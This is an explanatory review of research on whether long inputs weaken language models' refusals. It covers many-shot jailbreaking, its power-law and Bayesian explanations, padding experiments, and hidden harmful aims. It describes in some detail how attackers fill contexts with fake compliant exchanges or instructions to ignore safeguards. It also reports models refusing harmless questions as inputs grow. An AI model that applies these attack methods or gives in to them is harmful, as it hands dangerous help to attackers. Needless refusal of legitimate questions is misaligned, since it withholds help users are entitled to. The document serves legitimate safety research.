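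Tasks that require several steps still get harder with length, but here too models have improved quickly. GraphWalks fills the input with a list of connections in a network and asks the model to trace a path outward from one point. On inputs of 256,000 to a million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 80.0 percent in April 2026, compared with 38.7 percent for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 and 21.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an online summary of the model's results. By June, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 percent at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 percent at a million, according to Agentpedia, a guide for developers that cites Anthropic's documentation. On a simpler version, which asks only which points lead directly to a given one, it scored 97.5 percent at a million tokens.

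The fall from 91.1 to 79.4 can't be attributed to length alone, because a longer GraphWalks input also contains a bigger network. The model has more to search and more chances to make a mistake. Du and colleagues, by contrast, kept the task the same and added only padding.

Independent tests are closer to real work but are even less informative about the effect of length. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares models, introduced a test of reasoning over sets of documents between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens long. OpenAI's o3 had the best score in August 2025, at 69.3 percent. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* ranked the Chinese model Kimi K3 first, with 88.7 percent on a revised version of the test.

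Medical records remain much harder. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests whether models can combine information from long, fragmented patient files. An answer passes only if it is complete and does not contradict the record. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best pass rate in late November 2026, at 43.9 percent. The best accuracy score was 98.9 percent and the best completeness score was 64.8 percent, so leading models seldom contradict the file but often omit information.

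Models could omit things because length made them overlook relevant text or simply because the task was difficult. Neither test has a version in which the model receives only the relevant pages, so neither can separate the two explanations. Nobody seems to have repeated Du and colleagues' experiment on the leading models of 2026, although the whitespace version needs only ordinary access to a model. Given how little GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost, newer models probably lose very little at 30,000 tokens. The effect at 500,000 tokens is unclear. Near-perfect retrieval doesn't settle it because, as Du and colleagues argued, a model can find the evidence and still misuse it.

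### From lost ability to lost judgment

Du and colleagues show that length can harm a model's use of information, but not that it changes what the model is disposed to do. Each problem has a correct answer, and nothing in the input pushes the model toward a particular wrong one, so a lower score doesn't show whether length would make the model more or less likely to defer to a user.

People worry that a model with weaker judgment will comply more, agree more or stop following its instructions. A general loss of ability could make these behaviors more or less common. For example, a reply like the one about x2 would have raised the refusal rate in a test of harmful requests. Hsieh and colleagues noticed that as inputs grew, several models relied more on knowledge from training and, on tasks that called for more than retrieval, copied more from the input. Relying on trained knowledge should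 help a model resist a user's false claim, while copying should make it more likely to repeat the claim.

A loss of ability can nevertheless look like a loss of independence. Suppose a user says that a treaty dates from 1648 when it dates from 1658. A model that has trouble recalling the date repeats the user's year because it is the only one in the context, so the failure of recall looks like agreement. The multiple-choice results support this concern, because many of those questions depend on facts that the model learned in training, and Llama did much worse on them even when it couldn't attend to the padding.

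Researchers could separate lost knowledge from a greater willingness to agree by asking about the same facts neutrally at the same context length. Suppose a longer context makes the model agree with a user's false date 10 percentage points more often. If the model also gets the date wrong 10 points more often when nobody has suggested a year, lost knowledge is enough to explain the change. If neutral accuracy holds steady, the model has become more willing to go along with the user.

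Du and colleagues' design needs only a small change to test refusals. Researchers could replace the evidence with a harmful request, end with an instruction to answer it, and fill the space between with masked padding. In separate runs, they would need to check that the model can recite the request, still labels it harmful, and still handles comparable harmless requests as well as before. If the model passes these checks but refuses less often, it has lost some of its disposition to refuse. Failing to recognise the request as harmful would instead mean it has lost an ability, which may be just as dangerous but needs a different fix.

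It would also help to know whether a model's refusals weaken together with its use of long inputs. If poor use of long inputs weakens refusals, then adjusting a model's position encoding, which improved its scores on NoLiMa, should also restore some refusals, as should having the model recite the request before it answers. OpenAI's models, which improved from 73.8 to 96.3 percent between two generations, should also have become clearly better at maintaining their safeguards at the same lengths. If refusals weaken just as much in the newer model, the cause must be something other than its ability to find what it has read.

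## Does many-shot jailbreaking work through length or through examples?

Many-shot jailbreaking is a well-documented case in which a longer input makes a model refuse less. The attacker fills the context with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then puts the real request at the end. A well-trained model still refuses after a handful of these exchanges but may answer after hundreds. The attack became practical in 2023, when context windows grew large enough to hold that many. Because each exchange adds both tokens and another demonstration of compliance, we can't tell from the basic attack whether the length or the examples matter.

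### How compliance grows with the number of examples

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested the attack on five models, including Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4. When they asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception, it gave a harmful answer 0.4 percent of the time after one example, 1.2 percent after eight, 18 percent after 32, 51 percent after 128 and 73 percent after 205. For three other kinds of harmful request, the rate after 205 examples was between 39 and 68 percent. The rates were still rising at the longest inputs, which had nearly 70,000 tokens.

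Counting harmful answers reveals little when nearly every attempt fails, so the researchers also measured the probability that a model assigned to a particular harmful answer. They reported it as a negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability. This is 0 if the model is certain to give that answer, and it grows as the answer becomes less likely. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

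−log P = C × n^(−α) + K

Here P is the probability of the harmful answer and n is the number of examples. C sets the starting level and, if K is zero, equals the value after one example. The exponent α sets how quickly the value falls as n grows. K is a floor the value approaches, so a large K would keep the harmful answer unlikely however many examples the attacker added. If K is zero, the law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales, with C as its intercept and α as its slope.

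As an invented example, suppose C is 4, α is 0.5 and K is 0. After 16 examples, −log P is 4 × 16^(−0.5) = 1, so P is about 37 percent. Every time the number of examples quadruples, −log P halves. The table also shows what happens if C doubles or α halves.

| Probability of the harmful answer | 1 example | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 4, α = 0.5 | 2% | 14% | 37% | 61% | 78% |
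| Higher intercept (C = 8, α = 0.5) | 0.03% | 2% | 14% | 37% | 61% |
| Lower slope (C = 4, α = 0.25) | 2% | 6% | 14% | 24% | 37% |

Anil and colleagues tracked the intercept and slope during supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for them. Both raised the intercept, but neither reduced the slope. In the invented case, doubling C makes the model far safer after one example, but an attacker can undo this by using four times as many examples. Training the model on the attack itself had much the same result.

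The attack seems to be a form of in-context learning. When Anil and colleagues gave the model underlying Claude 2.0 growing numbers of examples from harmless tests of logic, trivia and common sense, its performance also followed power laws. The attack needed fewer examples to work on larger models in the Claude 2.0 family, which fits this explanation because larger models often learn faster from examples.

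The similar curves are only weak evidence, however, because more than one mechanism can produce that shape. Models predict ordinary text better as they read more of it, and that improvement follows a power law even though the text doesn't demonstrate any particular task. Anil and colleagues also showed mathematically that a simplified model could produce such a curve in two ways. It could average over the examples, which becomes more precise as examples accumulate, or it could give a shrinking share of its attention to the first token of the input, which is a kind of dilution.

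Varying the topic of the examples helps separate their effect from that of length. When Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception, examples drawn only from discrimination didn't work, but examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. Both versions used the same numbers of examples, so length is unlikely to explain the difference. In a separate test with 205 examples, adding a warning before and after the input cut the attack's success rate from 61 to 2 percent, even though it made the input slightly longer.

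### Examples as evidence about the assistant

One explanation of in-context learning is that the examples serve as evidence about who is speaking. During pretraining, a model reads text by many kinds of speaker, and to predict a dialogue well it has to infer which kind is speaking. Post-training makes a cautious assistant by far the most likely speaker at the start. But a cautious assistant would rarely answer a harmful question, so each harmful answer in the context makes a compliant assistant more probable.

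Under Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds that the assistant is compliant by the example's probability if the assistant is compliant, divided by its probability if the assistant is cautious. An answer that is twice as likely from a compliant assistant as from a cautious one doubles the odds. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses this rule to model how examples affect jailbreaks.

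If this account is right, length matters only because it makes room for more examples. A recipe is about equally likely to appear whether the assistant is cautious or compliant, so even 100,000 tokens of recipes should not change the odds that the assistant is compliant. The share of harmful examples should matter, though. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) uses a similar model to derive that, for a fixed total number of examples, a jailbreak becomes more likely as more of them are harmful.

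The account may also explain why varied examples work better than narrow ones. Two hundred answers about discrimination could come from an assistant that is prejudiced but otherwise careful. Answers on many harmful subjects are hard to explain unless the assistant will answer almost anything.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the idea into a numerical prediction. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 yes-or-no answers in the manner of, for example, a psychopath or a narcissist, and measured the probability that its next answer would fit the same persona. Their model of the log odds, leaving out a term for changes to the model's internal activity, is:

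log odds = b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the log odds before any examples, N is the number of examples, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α makes later examples count for less. This α is not the slope in Anil and colleagues' law.

Suppose b is −4, γ is 0.5 and α is 0.5 (again, invented numbers). The persona's probability is 2 percent with no examples, 12 percent after 16, 50 percent after 64 and 88 percent after 144. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The tipping point comes when the evidence cancels out the starting odds, here at (4 ÷ 0.5)² = 64 examples.

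Across five personas, the predicted and observed probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 on held-out data. For the tipping points, the correlation was 0.97. Bigelow and colleagues could also move the tipping point without adding text, by pushing the model's internal activity toward or away from the persona. The effect matched what their equation predicts for a change in b.

In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. They found that post-training lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour but did not make that behaviour harder to learn from examples. This closely matches what Anil and colleagues found for the intercept and slope.

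A good fit doesn't prove that models perform Bayesian inference. Bigelow and colleagues added the discount on later examples because earlier studies had found that the benefit of extra examples tapers off, but the discount doesn't follow from Bayes' rule if the examples are independent. Other formulas also fit well. On small models trained with artificial data, Arora and colleagues' Bayesian formula and three rivals all fitted the full curves with average errors of about 3 percent. When the researchers fitted each formula to only the first 5 percent of the curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula did best, with an error of 4.9 percent compared with 6.2 percent for the power law.

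*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) explains the effect differently: the examples act like a small amount of further training. As their number grows, the model's internal representation of the final request moves away from the region associated with refusal. The two explanations may describe the same process at different levels. Both depend on what the examples show and don't require length to have an effect of its own.

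Either account could apply to ordinary conversations, if the model treats its own earlier concessions as examples. But a user who reaches message two hundred will rarely have received hundreds of harmful answers, so the attack is a poor guide to how large the effect would be there.

### Long inputs without harmful examples

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that context length was the main factor in whether an attack succeeded. They tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, mainly on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models from 2024. Harmless examples, and even meaningless text, often worked as well as harmful examples.

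Their experiments used 50 harmful requests that several models had refused when given no examples. The researchers varied the number of examples in the context, their topics and whether they were harmful. They also replaced the examples with Paul Graham's essays or with lorem ipsum, a meaningless placeholder text. In these comparisons, an instruction at the start told the model to ignore its safeguards.

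The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded with this instruction in place. All columns except the first are for contexts of about 128,000 tokens.

| Model | No added text | Harmful examples | Harmless examples | Meaningless examples | Essays | Meaningless prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10 | 87 | 71 | 10 | 68 | 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 36 | 14 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 27 |
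| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 85 | 33 | 76 | 15 | 95 |

Kim and colleagues were right that an attack doesn't need harmful examples. With Llama 3.1 70B, meaningless prose was more effective than harmful examples. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the Bayesian account, in which only demonstrations of harmful compliance count as evidence.

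But the same results are evidence against length being the main factor. The long contexts were all about the same length, yet Llama 3.1 70B's rate ranged from 15 to 95 percent, depending on what they contained. For four of the six models, no kind of text raised the rate by more than about 3 points, and Qwen 2.5 14B complied less often when given any of the long contexts than when given none.

The results for short inputs point even more strongly to content. Adding one harmless question and answer, about 250 tokens, raised Llama 3.1 70B's rate from 3 to 83 percent. One harmful example of similar length raised it to 47 percent, and a meaningless one only to about 5. Text this short is very unlikely to have had its effect through length. An ordinary, helpful answer after the adversarial instruction may have made the instruction seem to be in force, while a harmful answer did the same but also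 made the attack easier to recognize.

Kim and colleagues report that as the inputs grew, attack success peaked early, declined over a long range, and rebounded near the maximum length. With essays as padding, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 91 percent of the requests at about 8,000 tokens but only 15 percent at 128,000. Dilution could explain the decline, because the adversarial instruction stayed at the front while its share of the input shrank.

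### What the adversarial instruction hides

The adversarial instruction makes it hard to attribute these results to length alone. In the four-way design described earlier, Kim and colleagues' padding tests would all be on the persuasive side, because the instruction pushes the model to comply whatever the padding contains. The tests can show that extra text changes how well such an instruction works, but not that harmless text weakens refusals when nothing else in the context encourages compliance.

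The researchers tested an ordinary instruction to be helpful, but only with harmful examples. At about 64,000 tokens, none of the six models complied with more than 10 percent of the requests. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 92 percent and Llama 3.1 70B with 78 percent. Qwen 2.5 14B reached 22 percent, and the other three stayed below 5 percent.

The sudden jump is the study's best evidence that length matters. With the adversarial instruction and essays as padding, Qwen 2.5 7B's rate also rose from 10 to 68 percent over the same doubling of length, although the essays demonstrated no compliance. But 128,000 tokens was the limit of these models' context windows, so the cause might be closeness to that limit rather than the number of tokens. The jump also depended on the text, because Llama 3.1 70B's rate with essays barely changed over that doubling, from 17 to 15 percent.

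Some of the apparent compliance might also have reflected a loss of ability. GPT-4o judged whether the model had accepted or rejected each request, so it could have counted a confused reply that didn't refuse as a successful jailbreak, even if the reply contained nothing harmful. Testing harmless requests at the same lengths would have helped to show whether the models could still answer properly.

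### The number of examples and their subject

Kim and colleagues also filled the same context with 128 long examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. At 128,000 tokens, the attack's success rates against Llama 3.1 70B were 88, 85 and 80 percent, respectively. Using sixteen times as many examples did not make the attack more effective, so length appears to matter more than the number of examples.

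However, all three versions contained about the same amount of harmful text. A long example may provide more evidence than a short one, and Arora and colleagues found in experiments with artificial data that models generally learned more from each example when the examples were longer. The test therefore shows that the number of examples is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from them, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from that of harmful content.

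At shorter lengths, the number of examples made a large difference. At about 8,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 6 percent of requests after eight long examples, 2 percent after 32 medium ones and 68 percent after 128 short ones. Length can't explain this gap, because the inputs were about equally long. The number of examples doesn't predict the results well either, since 128 medium examples, at about 32,000 tokens, produced only 4 percent compliance.

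The two studies also disagree about whether varied examples work better. Kim and colleagues found that examples on many subjects were not consistently better than examples on one. They suggest that the studies may differ because of where the examples came from. Theirs came mostly from public collections of harmful questions and answers, while Anil and colleagues generated new ones with a model that had no safety training. If examples work better when a model has not seen similar ones, public collections might make the attack look weaker than it is.

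Some of Kim and colleagues' later results fit the Bayesian account much better than their main conclusion does. Before instruction training, Llama 3.1 8B became more vulnerable when the examples were harmful but kept resisting when they were harmless. After training, it resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, so the model may have learned to treat a long run of harmful answers as a sign of an attack. If so, a weak effect from harmful examples doesn't show that examples never mattered.

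Content also mattered for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the researchers tested with its safety filters off. The jailbreak success rate rose from 14 percent with no examples to 31 percent with 512 varied harmful ones. With a single harmless example repeated 512 times, it fell from 13 to 3 percent. With the longest essay padding tested on this model, it fell from 16 percent to less than 1 percent. If longer contexts generally weakened refusals, the rate should have risen in all three tests.

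### Why the two studies measured different things

Anil and colleagues' power law describes the probability of a particular harmful answer, while Kim and colleagues counted successful attacks. These measures can give different results even for the same model. For Llama 3.1 8B, Kim and colleagues found that the negative log-likelihood fell steadily as they added examples, but the success rate stayed near zero over most of the range.

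Suppose the examples raise the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in a thousand. The negative log-likelihood halves, from 13.8 to 6.9, but a test with 50 requests would probably still record no successes. Measuring probability can detect such a change early and, as *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) explains, lets researchers estimate the effect of more examples than the context window can hold.

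However, a particular answer can become more likely for reasons that have little to do with harm. The examples also show the model the length and style of the answers, which makes similar answers easier to predict. Kim and colleagues object that the negative log-likelihood tends to fall with longer contexts anyway. Success rates are closer to what a developer needs to know, although they depend on the judge and can miss small changes.

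With only 50 requests, the success rates are also imprecise. An observed rate of 50 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Kim and colleagues repeated each experiment five times with the examples in a different order, but they used the same requests each time, so the small variation between runs doesn't show how well the results would carry over to other requests. The imprecision matters little for a jump from 10 to 92 percent, but it makes many of the smaller differences uncertain.

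The choice of measure can't explain the whole disagreement, because Anil and colleagues also counted successes and found that they rose with the number of harmful examples. Overall, the evidence favours examples over length as the reason the original attack on Claude 2.0 worked. Kim and colleagues show that other kinds of text can also make an adversarial instruction more effective, especially near the limit of some models' context windows.

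### What is known about current models

The detailed results above come from models released in 2023 and 2024. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, published in May 2026, reports that adding one example of safe behaviour made such attacks substantially less successful on both open-weight and commercial models. So the attacks must still have worked on at least some of the models tested without that example.

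Tests of a commercial service may be weak evidence about the underlying model. In its summary of the original research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic said it had more success with methods that classify and modify inputs before they reach the model. A service protected this way could block an attack that would still work on the model itself.

Safety tests can also give different results for single requests and conversations. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations. These results don't show how either model would respond to a prompt containing hundreds of examples of compliance.

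Models with million-token context windows would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could keep the harmful examples and an ordinary instruction fixed while adding harmless text between the examples, with the total far below the model's limit. On the Bayesian account, the jailbreak's success rate should hardly change, but it should rise if length itself weakens refusals.

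## Do models refuse less when harmless text surrounds a harmful request?

A direct test of whether length weakens refusals surrounds a harmful request with neutral text that contains no harmful examples or instructions to ignore safeguards. In the studies that come close to this design, some models refused less as the text grew, some refused more, and many hardly changed.

### Padding around an agent's task

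*When Refusals Fail* tested agents on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful multi-step tasks, such as making a fake video of two politicians and posting it as real. The tools are simulated, so nothing reaches the internet. The public test set has 44 tasks in eight categories, including fraud and disinformation, and each task comes in four versions. The researchers used the easiest version, which gives step-by-step instructions and names the first tool to use, because they wanted failures to come from the padding, not the task's difficulty. They used a rubric to score how much of each task the model completed and a second language model to judge whether it had refused.

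The padding was random tokens, fiction, reference articles or descriptions of other tasks. It ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens and came before or after the task description. The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the description.

| Model | Context window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1 million | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
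| Grok 4 Fast | 2 million | Fell from about 80% to somewhere between 10% and 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128,000 | Dipped slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the model's limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400,000 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tried |

The range for Grok 4 Fast reflects a contradiction in the paper. Its refusal rate fell from about 80 to about 10 percent according to the abstract, but halved according to the results section, which would put it at about 40 percent. Both are large falls, but the paper doesn't support a precise figure.

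GPT-5 is the clearest case of refusals that held. A fall from such a high rate would have been obvious, and there was none.

### What a changed refusal rate can mean

With 200,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks fell to about a third of its original value, partly because the model refused more and partly because it was less capable. It attempted about 60 percent of harmful tasks instead of 95. If it was also half as good at the tasks it attempted, its score would be 0.5 × 60 ÷ 95, or 32 percent of the original, assuming that refused tasks score nothing and that the two losses are independent.

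The extra refusals may reflect confusion rather than greater caution, since a model that reads a request followed by 200,000 tokens of gibberish may no longer be able to tell what the user wants. The later drop in refusals, at 800,000 tokens, does not show that the model had become more willing to comply with harmful requests, because its abilities continued to decline.

Grok 4 Fast's low refusal rate at 200,000 tokens is also hard to interpret, because the model couldn't complete even harmless tasks at that length. Refusing properly requires recognising the request and writing a coherent reply, so the low rate shows little about Grok's willingness to do harm. Results with shorter padding are better evidence. Grok's refusals began to fall after 5,000 tokens, well before its performance on harmless tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000. Grok may really have become less disposed to refuse,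 but it also refused some harmless tasks, so part of the early decline could be a loss of excessive caution.

A refusal rate also doesn't show when an agent refused. Some agents used at least one tool before they declined, for instance running a search and then refusing to post the result. These delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew with context length, especially for Grok. An agent that stops halfway may already have done some harm, but it is counted the same as one that declines immediately.

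Comparisons between the four models are rough. GPT-4.1-nano judged refusals for three of them, including itself. It missed many of GPT-5's refusals, which were often offers to do something harmless instead, so the researchers used GPT-4o and a stricter definition for GPT-5. Companies that provide access to a model may also add safety filters, and guardrails have trouble with long inputs too, which *LongGuard* attributes to dilution.

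Refusals can rise with length even when nothing in the input is harmful. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, filled the context with facts about an invented universe and asked questions that contained a wrong figure, such as whether a star was 500,000 kilometres wide when the text gave 412,000. The model should have corrected the figure. Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined to answer at 2,000 tokens, but declined 70 percent of the time at 64,000 and 90 percent at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5's refusal rate rose from 15 percent at 2,000 tokens to 79 percent at 512,000, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from almost zero to 25 percent.

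At 64,000 tokens, Haiku still answered nearly every plain question about the same universe correctly, so it had not simply lost track of the text. In a safety test that counted only refusals, a model that behaved this way would appear more principled as its input grew longer.

### When the surrounding text is on the same subject

Random tokens and novels are unrelated to the request, but people usually give a model a long document because they want to ask about it. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,543 test cases of this kind. Each pairs web documents on a sensitive subject, averaging 5,424 words, with an instruction that could lead to a harmful answer, such as rewriting a patient's symptoms to make a mild fever look serious. The researchers ran each case twice, with the instruction once before the document and once after it. They counted a case as safe only if both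 answers were safe, though an answer could be safe without being a refusal.

All 16 models had lower safety rates with the documents than with the instructions alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 94.0 to 76.8 percent, GPT-4o from 73.7 to 40.4, and Llama 3.1 8B from 74.2 to 13.4.

The scoring exaggerates these falls, because to count as safe a model has to give one safe answer without the document but two with it. If documents made no difference to GPT-4o and its two answers were independent, its safety rate would still fall from 73.7 to 54 percent (0.737 × 0.737), more than half of the observed drop. The two answers probably agree more often than independent ones would, so the distortion is probably smaller. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation predicts 55 percent, so scoring alone can't explain its fall to 13.4 percent.

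Lu and colleagues then tested whether the kind of text affected safety. For 400 of the instructions, they compared the original document with random words and with a document about a different type of harm, all of the same length. All four models in this test were least safe with the original document, and the other two texts had similar effects. Because the lengths were the same, the original document's content must have caused the extra loss of safety.

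The two Llama models gave fairly similar results with all three kinds of text, so most of their fall seems to come from simply having a long text there. The text's relevance made a bigger difference for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

In a separate test of length, the researchers took 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words, ranked the paragraphs by how closely they matched the harmful subject, and built shorter versions from the closest matches. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed as the document grew. Part of that first drop may again come from requiring two safe answers instead of one. But if length weakened their safeguards, the thousands of words added later should have made them somewhat less safe too.

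The Llama models became steadily less safe as the document grew. This is better evidence for a length effect, but longer versions also contained more text about the harmful subject, so length may not be the only cause. The test with random words suggests that length or dilution played some part.

It's less obvious why a relevant document should make a model less careful. In one case, GPT-4o mini refused a request for ways to attack software, but when the same request came with a document on the subject, the model listed methods that the document never mentioned. Lu and colleagues suggest that such documents activate related knowledge in the model. The document may also change what the request appears to mean. Someone who pastes in an article about fraud and asks how fraud works is more likely to be a student or a journalist than someone who asks without providing an article. If models respond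 to that difference, they are using evidence about the user, though the evidence is weak and easy to fake.

### A harmful aim that the model has to work out

In the tests described so far, the harmful request was stated openly. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) compared such requests with harmful aims that a model could discover only by combining scattered pieces of information. The study tested 15 models on 100 harmful aims, both without padding and inside 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from books.

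The condition with the openly stated request is also a fairly large padding test. On average, 100 percent of responses were safe with no padding, 96 percent at 16,000 tokens and 95 percent at 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 to 55 percent, which accounts for more than half of the average drop. At 64,000 tokens, the other 14 models were all above 90 percent, and GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and both Claude models were at 100. When the researchers ran three of the open-weight models on a larger set of 520 requests, the average was still 97.4 percent at 64,000 tokens.

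These numbers may slightly overstate the models' safety, because a response counted as safe unless it fully carried out the harmful aim, so a model that overlooked the request would pass. On matching harmless material, GPT-oss-20b, a small open-weight OpenAI model, responded correctly 95 percent of the time with no padding but only 75 percent at 64,000 tokens. Some of its 99 percent safety rate at that length may therefore come from overlooking harmful requests.

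Models did much worse when they had to infer the aim. The table shows the percentage of safe responses for six of the models, averaged over three ways of scattering the information.

| Model | Stated, no padding | Stated, 64,000 tokens | Inferred, no padding | Inferred, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 81 | 52 |
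| GPT-oss-120b | 100 | 98 | 91 | 40 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 100 | 100 | 44 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 55 | 27 | 6 |
| Average of all 15 | 100 | 95 | 56 | 42 |

The average falls by 58 points from the first column to the last. Length alone accounts for about 5 points, having to infer the aim accounts for about 44, and the other 8 or so come from the interaction between the two. Fu and colleagues caution that, given their margins of error, the results don't establish that the gap between stated and inferred aims widens with length.

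Safety rates also didn't fall steadily as padding increased. For inferred aims, the first 16,000 tokens of padding lowered the average safety rate by about 12 points, and the next 48,000 lowered it by only 1. Qwen3-Next and two other models had higher safety rates at 64,000 tokens than with no padding.

When a request hides a harmful aim, a model can go wrong in three ways. It may fail to work out the aim, in which case its answer is useless to an attacker and counts as safe. It may put the pieces together without noticing that the result is harmful. Or it may notice the harm and comply anyway. Only in the third case is the model clearly less inclined to refuse.

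The models that the researchers checked rarely failed to combine the pieces. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b combined scattered harmless information correctly at least 95 percent of the time, but only 40 to 53 percent of its responses to hidden harmful aims were safe.

The reasoning that GPT-oss-20b wrote before answering helps separate the other two failures. At 16,000 tokens and the lowest reasoning effort, the model showed no sign of recognising the harm in 73 percent of cases and recognised it but complied in 20 percent. At the highest effort, those figures fell to 13 and 10 percent. Most of the unsafe answers therefore came from missing the harm, but in a substantial minority the model recognised it and complied anyway. Written reasoning may not accurately reflect what a model has recognised, and Fu and colleagues treat this analysis as suggestive.

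More reasoning helped most in long contexts. With GPT-oss-120b, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of safe responses from 12 to 63 percent at 64,000 tokens, and from 72 to 92 percent with no padding. Length may therefore affect safety indirectly. *Reasoning Shift* found that models write less reasoning when the context is long, and a model that reasons less may miss more hidden harm, even if it is just as willing to refuse the harm it recognises.

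The same distinction matters in ordinary chats. OpenAI notes that signs of risk may be scattered over many messages or hidden among harmless ones. A chatbot that misses these signs needs to get better at recognizing risk, and making it firmer about refusing wouldn't necessarily help.

### Do the studies agree on a direction?

The effect of harmless text on refusals varies by model. The same random padding made GPT-4.1-nano refuse more and Grok 4 Fast refuse less. When the same books surrounded openly harmful requests, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused, while Gemini 3 Flash complied nearly half the time. The most consistent results are for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, which kept refusing in two studies with different requests and padding. But *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks, found that long, harmless text can lower refusals in some models.

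The kind of padding matters as well. Lu and colleagues found that relevant documents weakened models' safety more than random words of the same length did. In Kim and colleagues' tests, even meaningless text sometimes made models comply more, but those prompts also included instructions to ignore safeguards.

The position of a harmful instruction may affect whether a model refuses it. Lu and colleagues give examples in which Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B answered harmfully when the instruction came before a long document but safely when it came after. They chose these examples as illustrations, so we can't tell how common the pattern is. The pattern fits the result in *When Refusals Fail* that agents lost their abilities more slowly when the task description came after the padding. But that result was about ability, and a model that understands an instruction better could become better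 at carrying it out as well as at refusing it.

Harmless text can change how often models refuse, even when it is far too short for length to matter. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one harmless exchange before a request made all nine models tested less likely to comply. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, Kim and colleagues found that a single harmless exchange after an adversarial instruction made compliance far more common. Because a few hundred tokens can have effects this large, a change at 100,000 tokens can't be attributed to length without testing a short sample of the same text.

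Most recent tests of long sessions change more than the amount of harmless text. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safety began to fall within the first few turns and kept falling, even as more of the user's messages looked safe. But the user kept seeking harmful help, and the model's concessions stayed in the context. The paper warns that its results don't show that accumulated context is the only cause. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes live dialogues with simulated users. These can reveal problems that appear only late in a conversation, but they can't isolate the effect of length either.

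*Governance Decay* (2026) comes closer, because its sessions put a forbidden request after a long run of harmless tasks. The seven models tested included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. After the session was compacted into a summary, the models often broke rules that an organisation had set at the start, but they still mostly refused requests they had been trained to refuse. This suggests that trained refusals are more robust than rules that exist only in the context, but it is weak evidence about the effect of length alone, because the comparison measures the effect of summarising the session.

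No published study seems to have tested the leading models of late 2026 on harmful requests surrounded by harmless filler at anywhere near the million tokens they accept. The results for GPT-5.2 and the Claude models make a large effect unlikely at 64,000 tokens when the request is explicit, but they don't establish whether one occurs at longer lengths.

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) best separates the possible causes, though it used older models and a different kind of task. It tested six models by asking them to translate hateful passages of about 100 tokens. Repeating a passage to make the input longer barely changed how often four of the models produced harmful text. Llama 2 and Llama 3 produced it more often, by up to 8 and 21 percentage points respectively, but only near their maximum input length.

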